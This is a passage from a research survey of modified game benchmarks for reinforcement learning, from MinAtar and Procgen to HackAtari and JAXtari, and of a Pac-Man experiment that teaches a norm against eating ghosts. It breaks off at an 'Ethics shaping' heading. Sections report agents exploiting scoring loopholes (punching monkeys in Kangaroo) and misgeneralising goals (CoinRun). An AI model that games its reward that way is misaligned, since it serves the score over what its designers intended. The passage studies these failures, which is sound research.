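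MinAtar shows the agent a 10 by 10 grid with several layers. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) explains that each layer stands for one kind of object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks in Breakout. A square contains 1 if the object is there and 0 otherwise. A game with five kinds of object therefore gives the agent 500 zeros and ones, whereas a DQN receives 28,224 grey values from its four frames. Young and Tian used the computing time they saved to try more step sizes and do more training runs than is usual with the ALE.

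The MinAtar miniatures keep the main mechanics of the Atari games but change much else. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) notes that the ball in MinAtar's Breakout starts from a random position and that the previous action repeats 10% of the time by default. According to *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), each brick is worth one point, and new rows keep appearing after the player has cleared the old ones. The Atari game ends after two walls worth 432 points each. A researcher can use MinAtar to compare learning methods with little compute, but can't learn much from it about how an agent trained on the full game processes the screen.

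Procgen addresses a different shortcoming of Atari games, their reuse of the same few levels in every play. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, designed 16 new games in which a program generates the levels, varying the layout, the images, and where and when objects appear. Within a level, the same actions always lead to the same result. The agent sees colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and has 15 actions. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) describes the games as faster to simulate than Atari. In the usual procedure, which *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows, the agent trains on the first 200 levels of a game and the researcher tests it on levels drawn from the full range. A much higher score on the training levels shows that the agent has learned those levels rather than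 the game.

Testing an agent on newly generated levels shows that it generalises badly but not what it failed to learn, because a new level differs from the old ones in many ways at once. The generated levels also share any regularity that the designers did not think to vary. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the coin was always at the end of the level, and agents learned to run to the end rather than to the coin. To discover this, researchers had to move the coin, which is the kind of targeted edit that Toybox and HackAtari allow.

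### Faster rewrites in 2025 and 2026

Recent frameworks move the game to the graphics processor, where thousands of copies can run at once alongside the learning program. *Octax* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) does this by emulating CHIP-8, a simple virtual computer from the 1970s with a black-and-white display of 64 by 32 pixels, rather than by copying Atari games. It runs 21 of the original CHIP-8 games, including versions of Pong and Tetris. The researcher has to locate the score in each game's memory and write a rule for detecting the end of the game. Radji and colleagues also use language models to write new games in CHIP-8 code.

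On a workstation with one consumer graphics card, Octax reached about 350,000 steps per second. EnvPool, which runs many emulated Atari games at once on ordinary processor cores, levelled off at about 25,000 on the same machine. This gap depends on the hardware. In Delfosse and colleagues' tests for JAXtari, EnvPool reached 280,000 steps per second on a server with 128 cores.

JAXtari lets researchers change a game in two ways. They can replace a rule, an image or a number before the program compiles the game, or they can let the game take its normal step and then modify the result with their own code, much as HackAtari does. To remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, for instance, a researcher can replace the function that controls them with one that does nothing, or erase them after every step. The first method runs faster because the change becomes part of the compiled game. Researchers can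 also combine several changes in one version.

Some games have more ready-made changes than others. Ms. Pac-Man has twelve, including versions with one, two or three ghosts, randomly moving ghosts, and ghosts locked in their cage. One version gives no points for pellets and multiplies the points for eating ghosts, but no version forbids eating them, so a researcher would have to write that rule. At least 18 games, including Amidar, have no ready-made changes yet.

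Language models helped check JAXtari's code by searching for missing rules and for code that the manuals did not explain. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo from ice blocks, reversing the direction of a row of ice normally uses up one block. In JAXtari's code, reversals stopped using up blocks once the igloo was complete, which the written rules did not mention. Someone played the original and found that it behaves the same way. However, JAXtari leaves out the original games' mode and difficulty switches.

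In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had language models write the whole translation and check it. People supplied only the instructions and the test design. The models tested individual components, then combinations of them. Next they played full episodes in the old and new versions with the same actions and compared every step. In the final test, an agent trained in one version had to play the other.

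This last test is stricter than comparing rankings or learning curves, since an agent that relies on some small detail will do worse if that detail is different. In Pong, agents trained in the old version averaged 28.04 there and 28.01 in the new one, and training was 42 times as fast in the new version. But the old version was a modern rewrite with available source code, so the comparison does not show that a language model could reproduce the Atari original equally well. The claim of equivalence is also weaker for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Agents trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the old one. The difference of 107 exceeds the margin of 100 that Karten and colleagues had set for calling two versions equivalent, yet they count the test as passed.

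They also translated an emulator for the Game Boy, a handheld console, preserving the exact timing of its hardware. Agents transferred almost perfectly between the original and translated versions, but training was only 1.5 times as fast because reproducing a console in full detail allows few computational shortcuts.

### Fidelity and control

The three approaches make different compromises:

| | Rewriting the game (Toybox, JAXtari) | Editing its memory (HackAtari) | Simplifying or generating games (MinAtar, Procgen) |
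|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Similar for learning agents, but not identical | The original program still runs | Main mechanics only, or no original at all |
| Speed | About twice the ALE's through Gym for Toybox in two of its three games; at least a million steps per second for JAXtari | About the same as the ALE | Cheaper to run than Atari games |
| Range of changes | Any rule, object or image | What the game keeps in memory, plus colours and rewards | Mostly what the designers chose to vary |
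| Effort | Rebuilding and checking each game | Finding out what the memory cells do | Designing each game |

When a framework keeps the original game program, experimenters can change only what that program allows. Replacing the program lets them change everything, but the framework's makers then have to show that the unchanged parts still behave like the original.

How much fidelity a researcher needs depends on the question. Someone who trains an agent on Toybox's Amidar and tests it on an edited version is comparing two versions of the same software. Any mistake in the copy is present in both, so the comparison is still valid for that agent. Fidelity matters more for conclusions about agents that others have trained in the ALE. HackAtari has a clear advantage here because researchers can test those agents in it directly, whereas with Toybox or JAXtari they normally have to train new ones.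 Blüml and colleagues took most of their agents from the official repositories of earlier projects.

Greater control also makes it easier to design a misleading test. The JAXtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues cautions that some changes preserve the task while others alter its objective, difficulty or best policy. An agent trained on ordinary Ms. Pac-Man may score badly in the version without points for pellets because it keeps eating pellets. A low score would not show that it had failed to learn the maze. Blüml and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by testing mainly on simplifications, which they define as changes that leave human players' scores the same or higher. If an agent's score falls after such a change, added difficulty is a less likely explanation.

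## What altered games show about what an agent has learned

An agent that matches a person's score in a game may not have learned the same skills. A person who scores 800 points in Breakout can judge where the ball will come down and aim it at a chosen part of the wall, and it is reasonable to assume that a person needs these skills to reach that score. But an agent plays one game for millions of steps and can come to depend on regularities that a person would ignore, such as the exact route of an enemy. A regularity that an agent exploits in place of a skill is called a shortcut.

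An intervention can show whether an agent has learned a skill or a shortcut if it breaks the regularity behind the shortcut and leaves the skill as useful as before. The agent should then keep most of its score if it has the skill and lose it if it has only the shortcut. Changing only one thing in a game is difficult. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant parts of the game. For example, moving the player across the board also changes its distance from every enemy.

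### Returning and aiming the ball in Breakout

In 2018 Tosch and colleagues trained two Breakout agents with PPO, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. The agents averaged 407 and 777 points, respectively, out of a possible 864. The group then built altered starting positions in Toybox. Each agent played every position 30 times, with one life and at most four minutes of game time.

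Both agents coped well when the group launched the ball at 72 different angles. They scored nothing with a horizontal launch, but no player could have scored, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. From the other angles, the agent with more training cleared the whole wall in at least one trial. It had more trouble with vertical launches, because it sometimes kept hitting the ball straight up from the centre of the paddle and made no progress. Most of the launch angles were new to the agents, so their skill at returning the ball seems to carry over to unfamiliar situations. However, the test was less demanding than it sounds, since the ball already travels in many directions in ordinary play.

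The agents did much worse at aiming. In one test, Tosch and colleagues left a single brick on the board. The median time to hit it ranged from about 20 to 400 steps, depending on the brick's position. In tests where one accurate hit would complete a tunnel, the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. However the bricks were arranged, the agent with less training mostly hit the ball towards the right, while the one with more training favoured the centre column. Tosch and colleagues concluded that each agent was good at making only one specific tunnel.

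Digging a tunnel in ordinary play is therefore poor evidence that an agent planned to do so. The tests do not establish what the 2015 DQN had learned, because the group tested agents trained by a different method.

### Avoiding enemies in Amidar

To find out whether an agent had learned to avoid enemies in Amidar, Tosch and colleagues took one trained with A2C against enemies on fixed loops and tested it under each of Toybox's four rules for enemy movement. With the enemies in their usual places, far from the player, the agent scored easily at first under all four rules. It had fewer chances to score later, as the enemies closed in.

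The researchers next started the enemies close to the player, and the agent did surprisingly well. Its moves showed that at the beginning of the game it was using up its jumps, which let the player get past enemies unharmed. With the jump button disabled, the agent died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops. Tosch and colleagues took this as a sign that agents had memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies.

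That explanation is plausible, but the rules also differed in how close they kept enemies to the player. Enemies on fixed loops jumped back to their route, whereas enemies under the other three rules stayed near the player. The agent may have died because the enemies moved in an unfamiliar way or because they were close. A person without a jump button might also have died, but the group did not test this with human players.

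### Removing the shields in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. Tosch and colleagues removed two of them to see whether an agent would spend more time under the one that remained. They also ran games with all three shields and with none. They tracked the agent's horizontal position because the score does not fully reflect its behaviour. The agent's preferred positions did not appear to change in any condition.

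Perhaps the agent had never learned to use the shields. But the group also reported that in their version of Space Invaders, a program that picked actions at random could do fairly well, and the trained agent behaved the same whether or not the enemies moved randomly. An agent that can score without taking shelter has little reason to learn about shields, so we learn more from this test about the game than about the agent's limits.

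### Checking explanations drawn from saliency maps

Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain agents without altering the game. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the screen that marks the regions that most influence the agent's choice. To make one common type, the researcher blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the screen. If the map highlights the area around a tunnel in Breakout, a researcher might naturally conclude that the agent is aiming at the tunnel.

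Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. The papers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus of attention in all 46 claims, and went on to explain the agent's behaviour in 40. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

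The researchers used Toybox to test three explanations of this kind on agents trained with A2C. The first was that the tunnel in Breakout mattered to the agent. They slid all the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept it intact. If the explanation were right, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel and stayed equally bright. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern of brightness. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

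In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since the game always unfolds in the same way. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it just as often with a random number between 1 and 200
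- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and letting it count down

All four changes affected how many points the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, and the resets and random numbers clearly hurt it. The saliency maps looked almost the same, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly marked the score as important but did not show which changes would hurt the agent. The harm is consistent with the agent having memorised a route, though unfamiliar digits might also disturb the network in some other way.

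The last explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to light up as they approached. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the researchers found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness, though one of the five enemies grew brighter at close range, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers then moved the enemies closer or further away, and every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04.

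Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations with experiments. They call their choice of agent arbitrary, so their results are better evidence about the method than about Amidar agents in general.

### Making the game easier

The Amidar tests made the game harder as well as different. The HackAtari group's simplifications are meant to avoid this problem.

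In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely matches the ball's. An agent can therefore use the opponent's paddle to work out where to move its own. Saliency maps cannot expose this shortcut because they highlight the ball and both paddles. The Lazy Enemy variation can expose it by making the opponent stand still just when the agent needs to work out where to move. The ball behaves as usual, so a player who watches it should do as well as before.

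Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, most of them simplifications. Nearly all of the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The group measured each agent's margin over random play in both versions of a game and calculated:

performance change = (margin in altered game − margin in original game) ÷ margin in original game

A result of 0 means the agent did as well as before, and −100% means it did no better than random play. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. The PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15, so its margin over random play shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%.

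For comparison, the group recruited people online and kept the data from 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation of it for 15 more. The table gives typical scores in the original game and in the variation. IMPALA is a learning method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
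|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
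| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People started from much lower scores than the agents in most of these games, but Blüml and colleagues found that people's results rose in 13 of the 15 games after the games were altered, slipped a little in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' losses were far larger. IMPALA did best among the deep learning agents, yet it lost more than half its margin in 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, the DQN failed to get its chicken across the road even when nothing on it was moving.

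Not every change hurt the agents. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, the DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stood still. Small details could also reverse a result. In another version of Freeway, which stops the cars at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39 instead of 7.6, while IMPALA scored 11 instead of 35. Each agent depended on some feature of the picture that one version kept and the other removed, rather than having a general problem with stationary traffic.

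### The agents that held up best

Averaged over all the variations, IMPALA still scored above the expert human reference. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its distributed data collection and smoother policy updates may be responsible. IMPALA also used a more elaborate network than most of the other agents, which could equally explain the result. However, the paper describes the PPO agents' network inconsistently, as simple in the main text but similar to IMPALA's in the appendix.

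SCoBots, agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels and choose actions with a decision tree, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Other agents in the study also received some description of the objects, and colour changes affected them little. In Boxing, the PPO agent that saw pixels fell from 99 to −1 when the player turned red, while a version that saw only the outlines of objects stayed at 96, largely because the software gives it the same outlines whatever the colours. The object-based agents had much more trouble when the game itself changed, and all of them scored zero in Kangaroo when the monkeys and coconuts were removed.

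### Goal misgeneralisation and scoring loopholes

Sometimes an agent plays an altered game skilfully but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is CoinRun, where agents ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Delfosse and colleagues credit this result to Langosco di Langosco and others (2022).

CoinRun rewarded agents for reaching the coin, so the reward itself was not at fault. The problem was that the coin was at the end of every training level. A policy of going to the coin therefore had the same value V(π) as a policy of going to the end, and training did not favor either one.

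A scoring loophole is a different problem, in which a game awards more points for behaviour its designers did not intend. According to its manual, the aim of Kangaroo is for the mother to rescue her joey. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points, and trained agents stay and punch. The DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19 when the dangers were removed, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. The agent had learned to do what the score rewarded, and the change removed that source of points.

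In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that can shoot enemies and rescue divers, and must surface for air. Agents usually learned to keep shooting until their oxygen ran out. When Delfosse and colleagues gave the submarine unlimited oxygen, agents also learned to collect groups of divers and bring them to the surface.

The researcher needs levels that separate the two goals in CoinRun, but a different reward in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues reproduced an earlier Kangaroo result in which agents received points for getting closer to the joey.

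### Whether the tests are fair

One could object that these agents failed at something nobody had trained them to do. Each agent's task was to maximise its score in one game, and it succeeded. Tosch and colleagues partly agree. They consider it perfectly reasonable for a policy to fit its training environment closely if the agent will only ever run there, but they add that a claim about reasoning or generalisation needs a separate test.

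Blüml and colleagues quote the 2015 DQN paper, which described agents as having to "generalize past experience to new situations", so it is fair to test agents in new situations. Their human study also addresses the objection that the altered games might simply be harder, since people did better in most of them.

The human comparison also has weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice. Only about eight people played each game, and their scores varied widely. In Frostbite, the 95% interval for the altered game runs from 1,369 to 15,306. People may also have known what to expect, whereas no agent received that kind of help. The consent form refers to "unknown changes", but the paper's example of the information page for Freeway states that all cars have stopped.

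People also bring knowledge from outside the game. Someone who sees a white boxer turn red can press a key to find out which figure responds. The agent had seen only the original colours in 200 million frames, so it could not have learned from training that colour was irrelevant. Its failure may therefore reflect a lack of experience as much as poor learning. Lazy Enemy is better evidence of poor learning, because everything the agent needed, including the ball, was on the screen throughout training.

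### Training on altered games

If lack of experience is the problem, training on altered games should help. Delfosse and colleagues compared PPO agents trained on an altered game from the start with agents that encountered the change only in testing. Both groups trained for 10 million frames.

| Game and change | Original game in training and testing | Change only in testing | Change in training and testing |
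|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, cars aligned | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |

The same learning method can therefore handle these altered games well. But each agent in the last column trained on a single variation and may have fitted its policy to that version. For example, an agent that has learned one new maze in Ms. Pac-Man may not have learned how to navigate mazes in general.

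An easier version of a game can also serve as a first stage of training. In one experiment, Delfosse and colleagues left out frame skipping, which made points in Freeway so rare that a C51 agent, a relative of the DQN, failed to learn. They then trained the agent for 7 million steps with the cars stopped, until it had learned that crossing the road earned points, and for another 3 million with the cars moving. The agent trained this way learned to cross. Agents also learned to reach the joey in a version of Kangaroo that removed the dangers and started the mother on a randomly chosen floor.

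Training on many variations at once can make a shortcut earn less reward than the intended behaviour. Suppose a researcher moved the coin in one out of every ten CoinRun levels. An agent that always ran to the end would miss the coin in those levels, unless it happened to touch it on the way, and would earn up to 10% less than an agent that looked for the coin. Training would then favour looking for the coin. Variety that leaves the coin in place, such as CoinRun's generated layouts and images, does not have this effect.

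A good score on a variation doesn't show that an agent can adapt if the agent has trained on that variation. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may come to overfit to HackAtari's own changes as more researchers use them. Researchers therefore have to keep some variations out of training and test on those. The test variations should differ in kind from the training ones. An agent that has practised with ten colours of car will probably manage an eleventh, but that is little evidence of how it will act in a variation where the cars stop.

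## Adding a moral rule to a game: Pac-Man forbidden to eat ghosts

To test an agent for shortcuts, researchers usually keep the game's aim and change the conditions. In an ethics experiment, they forbid something that earns points and observe whether the agent refrains from it. Pac-Man suits this purpose because eating ghosts earns bonus points but isn't necessary to clear the maze.

An experiment of this kind needs a norm, a measure of the score lost by obeying it, and a count of violations. A norm is a rule that forbids, requires or permits an action, whatever the score. The score lost is the best possible score without the norm minus the best possible score with it. A violation is an action or event that breaks the norm. The researcher counts violations separately from the score because an agent can score badly for many reasons unrelated to the norm.

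If obeying a norm doesn't lower the score, obedience is hard to interpret. Suppose the norm forbade Pac-Man to touch a ghost that can kill him. An agent trained only on the score would try to avoid the ghost anyway, because touching it loses the game, so the researcher could not tell whether the norm had made any difference.

### How a norm differs from a reward and a safety limit

Researchers often teach a norm by adding a penalty to the reward, but a penalty does not guarantee obedience. If the game awards 200 points for eating a ghost and the researcher subtracts 100, the agent still gains 100 points from each ghost, so it can maximise its reward while violating the norm at every opportunity.

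*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between hard and soft constraints as ways to make a norm precise. Both start from an MDP in which an action can have a cost as well as a reward. A hard constraint gives the agent a cost budget of zero, so the agent must never violate the norm. A soft constraint penalizes each violation, and the agent tries to keep the total penalty low. In the paper's example, a driver breaks the speed limit in an emergency. A hard constraint forbids this, whereas a soft constraint allows it if the reason is important enough.

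A safety limit restricts the probability of a dangerous outcome. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), that outcome is a ghost catching Pac-Man. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a safety bound of 0.01 in its Pac-Man experiment. A limit on being caught usually helps the score, because agents that learn without one often run into ghosts while exploring and do very badly. A ban on eating ghosts lowers the score, because the player gives up points while in no danger.

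### The rules of the game and the price of obeying

The best-known experiment with this ban comes from researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, took their rules from a version of Pac-Man that the University of California, Berkeley, uses for teaching. Pac-Man has to eat all the dots in a small maze as quickly as possible. The points are:

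- 10 for each dot
- 500 for winning, which happens when Pac-Man has eaten every dot
- −500 for running into a normal ghost, which loses the game
- 200 for eating a "scared" ghost
- −1 for every step

The maze also has two special dots, called capsules or power pellets. When Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts become scared for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and can be eaten. An eaten ghost returns to the box in the centre and becomes dangerous again, so Pac-Man can eat each ghost at most once per capsule.

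The maze has 97 dots, and clearing it takes more than 100 steps. Without eating ghosts, the score therefore cannot exceed:

97 × 10 + 500 − 100 = 1,370

Noothigattu and colleagues give 2,170 points as the upper bound on the score when Pac-Man may eat ghosts. Forbidding it lowers the bound by 800 points, or 37%, to 1,370. The 800 points correspond to four ghosts at 200 points each, which implies two ghosts in the maze, since there are two capsules.

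Both bounds are slightly too high because they assume only 100 steps. The best game by the team's score-maximising agent came close, at 2,144 points. Reaching that total requires eating all four ghosts, so the agent must have done so and finished in 126 steps.

### Demonstrations by an artificial player

The researchers gave the learning agent 100 demonstrations, recordings of games in which the player avoided eating ghosts, but did not state the norm to it. This follows the bottom-up approach in machine ethics, in which a machine learns right and wrong from examples instead of written principles.

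Noothigattu and colleagues used a separate agent, rather than human players, to play these games. They first trained it on the ordinary score with an added penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten. The game still awarded 200 points per ghost, so eating one lowered the agent's total by 800. The agent learned to play well and to avoid eating ghosts as far as possible. To imitate human error, the researchers then replaced its chosen action with a random one 3% of the time, or about four times in a 126-step game.

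Noothigattu and colleagues say they would have preferred human demonstrations. They also note that nobody could produce demonstrations this way in a real application, because the exact rule would be unknown. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover a rule that the researchers had already written as a number. It is weaker evidence that the method could learn a norm from people. Human players would probably differ in how strictly they followed the rule, and their mistakes would tend to cluster in difficult situations, whereas random moves are spread evenly over the game.

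### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. To keep the search manageable, Noothigattu and colleagues assumed that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of four features:

reward = w₁ × dots eaten + w₂ × game won + w₃ × ghosts eaten + w₄ × game lost

To find the four weights, the method adds up each feature over each demonstrated game, counting later events less, and averages the totals across games. It then proposes a set of weights, works out the best policy for them and compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's.

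Ignoring discounting, a perfect demonstration has totals of 97 dots, one win, no ghosts eaten and no losses. A perfect score-maximising game has the same totals, except with four ghosts eaten. If the proposed weight for ghosts is positive, the best policy will eat ghosts, and its totals will not match the demonstrations'. A negative weight brings the policy's totals closer to the demonstrations'.

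The algorithm produces several candidate sets of weights, and the designer chooses one after inspecting the resulting policies. Glazier and colleagues note that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so weights that reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour well may not be the ones the demonstrator used.

The table shows the game's points and the weights that Noothigattu and colleagues learned from two sets of 100 games. Their score-maximising agent played one set, as a check on the method, and the artificial demonstrator played the other. The researchers then rescaled the rule-following weights to about the same overall size as the game's points. The last column approximates these rescaled weights by making them add up to the same total as the points, ignoring minus signs.

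| Event | Points in the game | Learned from score-maximising play | Learned from rule-following play | Rule-following weights, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +0.00244 | +0.00284 | +2.7 |
| Winning | +500 | +0.13880 | +0.05507 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +0.28249 | −0.97059 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.94917 | −0.23434 | −225 |

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so only their signs and proportions matter. In the check on ordinary play, the learned weights all have the correct signs. The researchers describe the learned reward as very similar to the original and almost equivalent in the policy it leads to. The proportions are less similar, since a ghost is worth 20 dots in the game but about 116 according to the learned weights.

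When the method learns from the rule-following games, the weight for eating ghosts becomes strongly negative, making it about four times as bad as losing. The method clearly learned that the norm is against eating ghosts, but the norm's exact strength is less certain, given the errors in the check.

The researchers' choice of features also made the problem easier. "Ghosts eaten" was one of only four events that could explain the demonstrations, so the method had to learn how good or bad eating ghosts was, but didn't have to discover that the norm concerned ghosts.

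### The rule-follower and the score-maximiser

Noothigattu and colleagues trained a rule-following policy, π_C (C for "constraint"), on the rescaled weights and a score-maximising policy, π_R (R for "reward"), on the ordinary points.

The agent used Q-learning with a short list of features instead of a table or a deep network. The features describe the situation a move would lead to, such as whether Pac-Man will eat a dot, how far away the next dot is, and whether he could collide with a scared or a normal ghost. The Q-value of a move is a weighted sum of its features, and learning adjusts the weights. This needs far less training than learning from pixels, but the agent is given the difference between scared and normal ghosts and doesn't have to learn it.

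Each policy then played 100 games:

| Policy | Average score | Upper bound | Share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-maximiser (π_R) | 1,675.86 | 2,170 | 77% |
| Rule-follower (π_C) | 1,268.52 | 1,370 | 93% |

The rule-follower ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or about three across all 100 games. It also played competently, and must have won at least 90 games to average 1,268.52 points. A lost game scores at least 1,000 points less than the bound, because the player misses the bonus and incurs the penalty for losing.

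The two averages differ by 407 points, about half the 800 that an ideal player would theoretically lose by obeying the rule. The difference is smaller because the score-maximiser fell well short of its maximum possible score.

The agent may commit few violations simply because it avoids all ghosts, whether normal or scared. A normal ghost can kill Pac-Man, and the norm forbids him to eat a scared one, so an agent that follows the norm has a reason to avoid both. The average of 0.03 violations doesn't show whether the agent does this or responds specifically to ghosts that Pac-Man could eat.

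### A bandit that chooses between the policies

Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons for adding a further stage even though the rule-follower already obeys. People who demonstrate what to avoid may not show how to score well, and demonstrations may be too costly or dangerous to collect in some situations. An agent that combines the two policies might also find a better mixture than any demonstrator did.

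They therefore added an orchestrator, a program that chooses at every step whether the rule-follower or the score-maximiser controls Pac-Man. The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, which learns from experience which option earns the most reward in a given context. Here the options are the two policies, and the context consists of a constant and Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost.

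During training, the orchestrator repeats the following steps:

1. It reads the context.
2. For each policy, it randomly draws one plausible estimate of the payoff, based on its experience so far. The less experience it has of a policy in such situations, the more widely these estimates vary, so it keeps trying options that it knows little about.
3. It chooses the policy with the higher estimate and carries out that policy's action.
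4. It calculates the payoff and updates its estimates.

The payoff for choosing policy k at time t is:

r_k(t) = λ ( r^C(t) + γV^C(s′) ) + (1 − λ) ( r^R(t) + γV^R(s′) )

The first bracket measures how well the step satisfied the norm. It contains the immediate reward r^C from the learned weights, plus the rule-follower's discounted value V^C of the next state s′. The second bracket does the same with the game's ordinary points and the score-maximiser's value of the next state. The next state's value matters because moving towards a scared ghost, for instance, doesn't violate the norm but makes a violation more likely.

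The researcher chooses the weight λ, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the points count, and Noothigattu and colleagues say the score-maximiser would always play. At λ = 1 only the learned weights count, and the rule-follower would always play.

Noothigattu and colleagues also describe two ways to combine the objectives earlier. One is to add the two reward functions and train a single policy on the sum. The other is to mix the demonstrations with recordings of score-maximising play before inferring a reward. They preferred to combine finished policies because an observer can then see which one is in control at any moment. They did not compare the three approaches experimentally, and they acknowledge that the policies themselves may be hard to interpret.

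### The jump between λ = 0.215 and λ = 0.22

For each value of λ, Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it for another 100. As λ rose, the number of ghosts eaten dropped abruptly, from many at every value up to 0.215 to almost none above 0.22.

A rough calculation suggests why the change is so abrupt. Suppose Pac-Man is beside a scared ghost, and consider only the immediate rewards. Eating it brings 200 points, which count with weight 1 − λ, and a learned penalty of about 930, which counts with weight λ. The two cancel out when:

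200 × (1 − λ) = 930 × λ, so λ ≈ 0.18

The points for eating a ghost outweigh the penalty only below this value of λ. The observed jump occurs at a slightly higher λ, which is unsurprising because the calculation ignores everything that happens after the ghost is eaten. All ghosts carry the same points and the same penalty, so eating nearly all of them stops being worthwhile at the same λ. If some ghosts were worth 50 points and others 1,000, the agent would probably stop eating them at different values of λ.

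The position of the jump depends on how the researchers rescaled the learned weights before combining them with the points, so it has no moral significance. If they had made those weights half as large, the break-even value would be about 0.30 by the same calculation. Setting λ to 0.2 therefore does not make an agent "20% ethical", and in this game such an agent eats ghosts freely.

### Switching when the ghosts turn edible

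At moderate values of λ above the jump, the orchestrator learned to switch policies during the game. It starts with the score-maximiser, switches to the rule-follower when Pac-Man eats a capsule and the ghosts become scared, and switches back when the effect wears off. The researchers' video shows an agent trained with λ = 0.4 doing this.

This is a sensible way to combine the two policies because Pac-Man can break the norm only when a ghost is scared. The rule-following policy is the safer choice then, and the agent can concentrate on points the rest of the time. An observer can check this pattern directly because the orchestrator's choice is visible at every step.

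But the researchers' choice of context made the pattern much easier to find. The orchestrator's only changing input was the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so its choice could not depend on anything else. Noothigattu and colleagues say that they restricted the context to demonstrate this behaviour and that a richer one would be possible. The experiment does not show whether the orchestrator could pick out the scared ghosts from dozens of irrelevant details.

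Glazier and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, later criticised the method for other reasons. It does not produce a separate statement of the norm that could be transferred to another game, and switching between two finished policies does not necessarily give the best overall balance between them. Their own method subtracts the ordinary reward from the reward inferred from the demonstrations, and the difference represents the norm. They tested it in small grid worlds, not in Pac-Man.

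The original title did not mention ethics, but a shorter 2019 version with the same results is titled *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. In both versions, the researchers say they chose the ban on eating ghosts as a demonstration. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the method gives no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral.

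Other researchers have reused the experiment under the name "Vegan Pac-Man". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaces the single ban with a more complex set of norms that define benevolence for Pac-Man, and reports that the agent ends up behaving the same way.

### Ethics shaping

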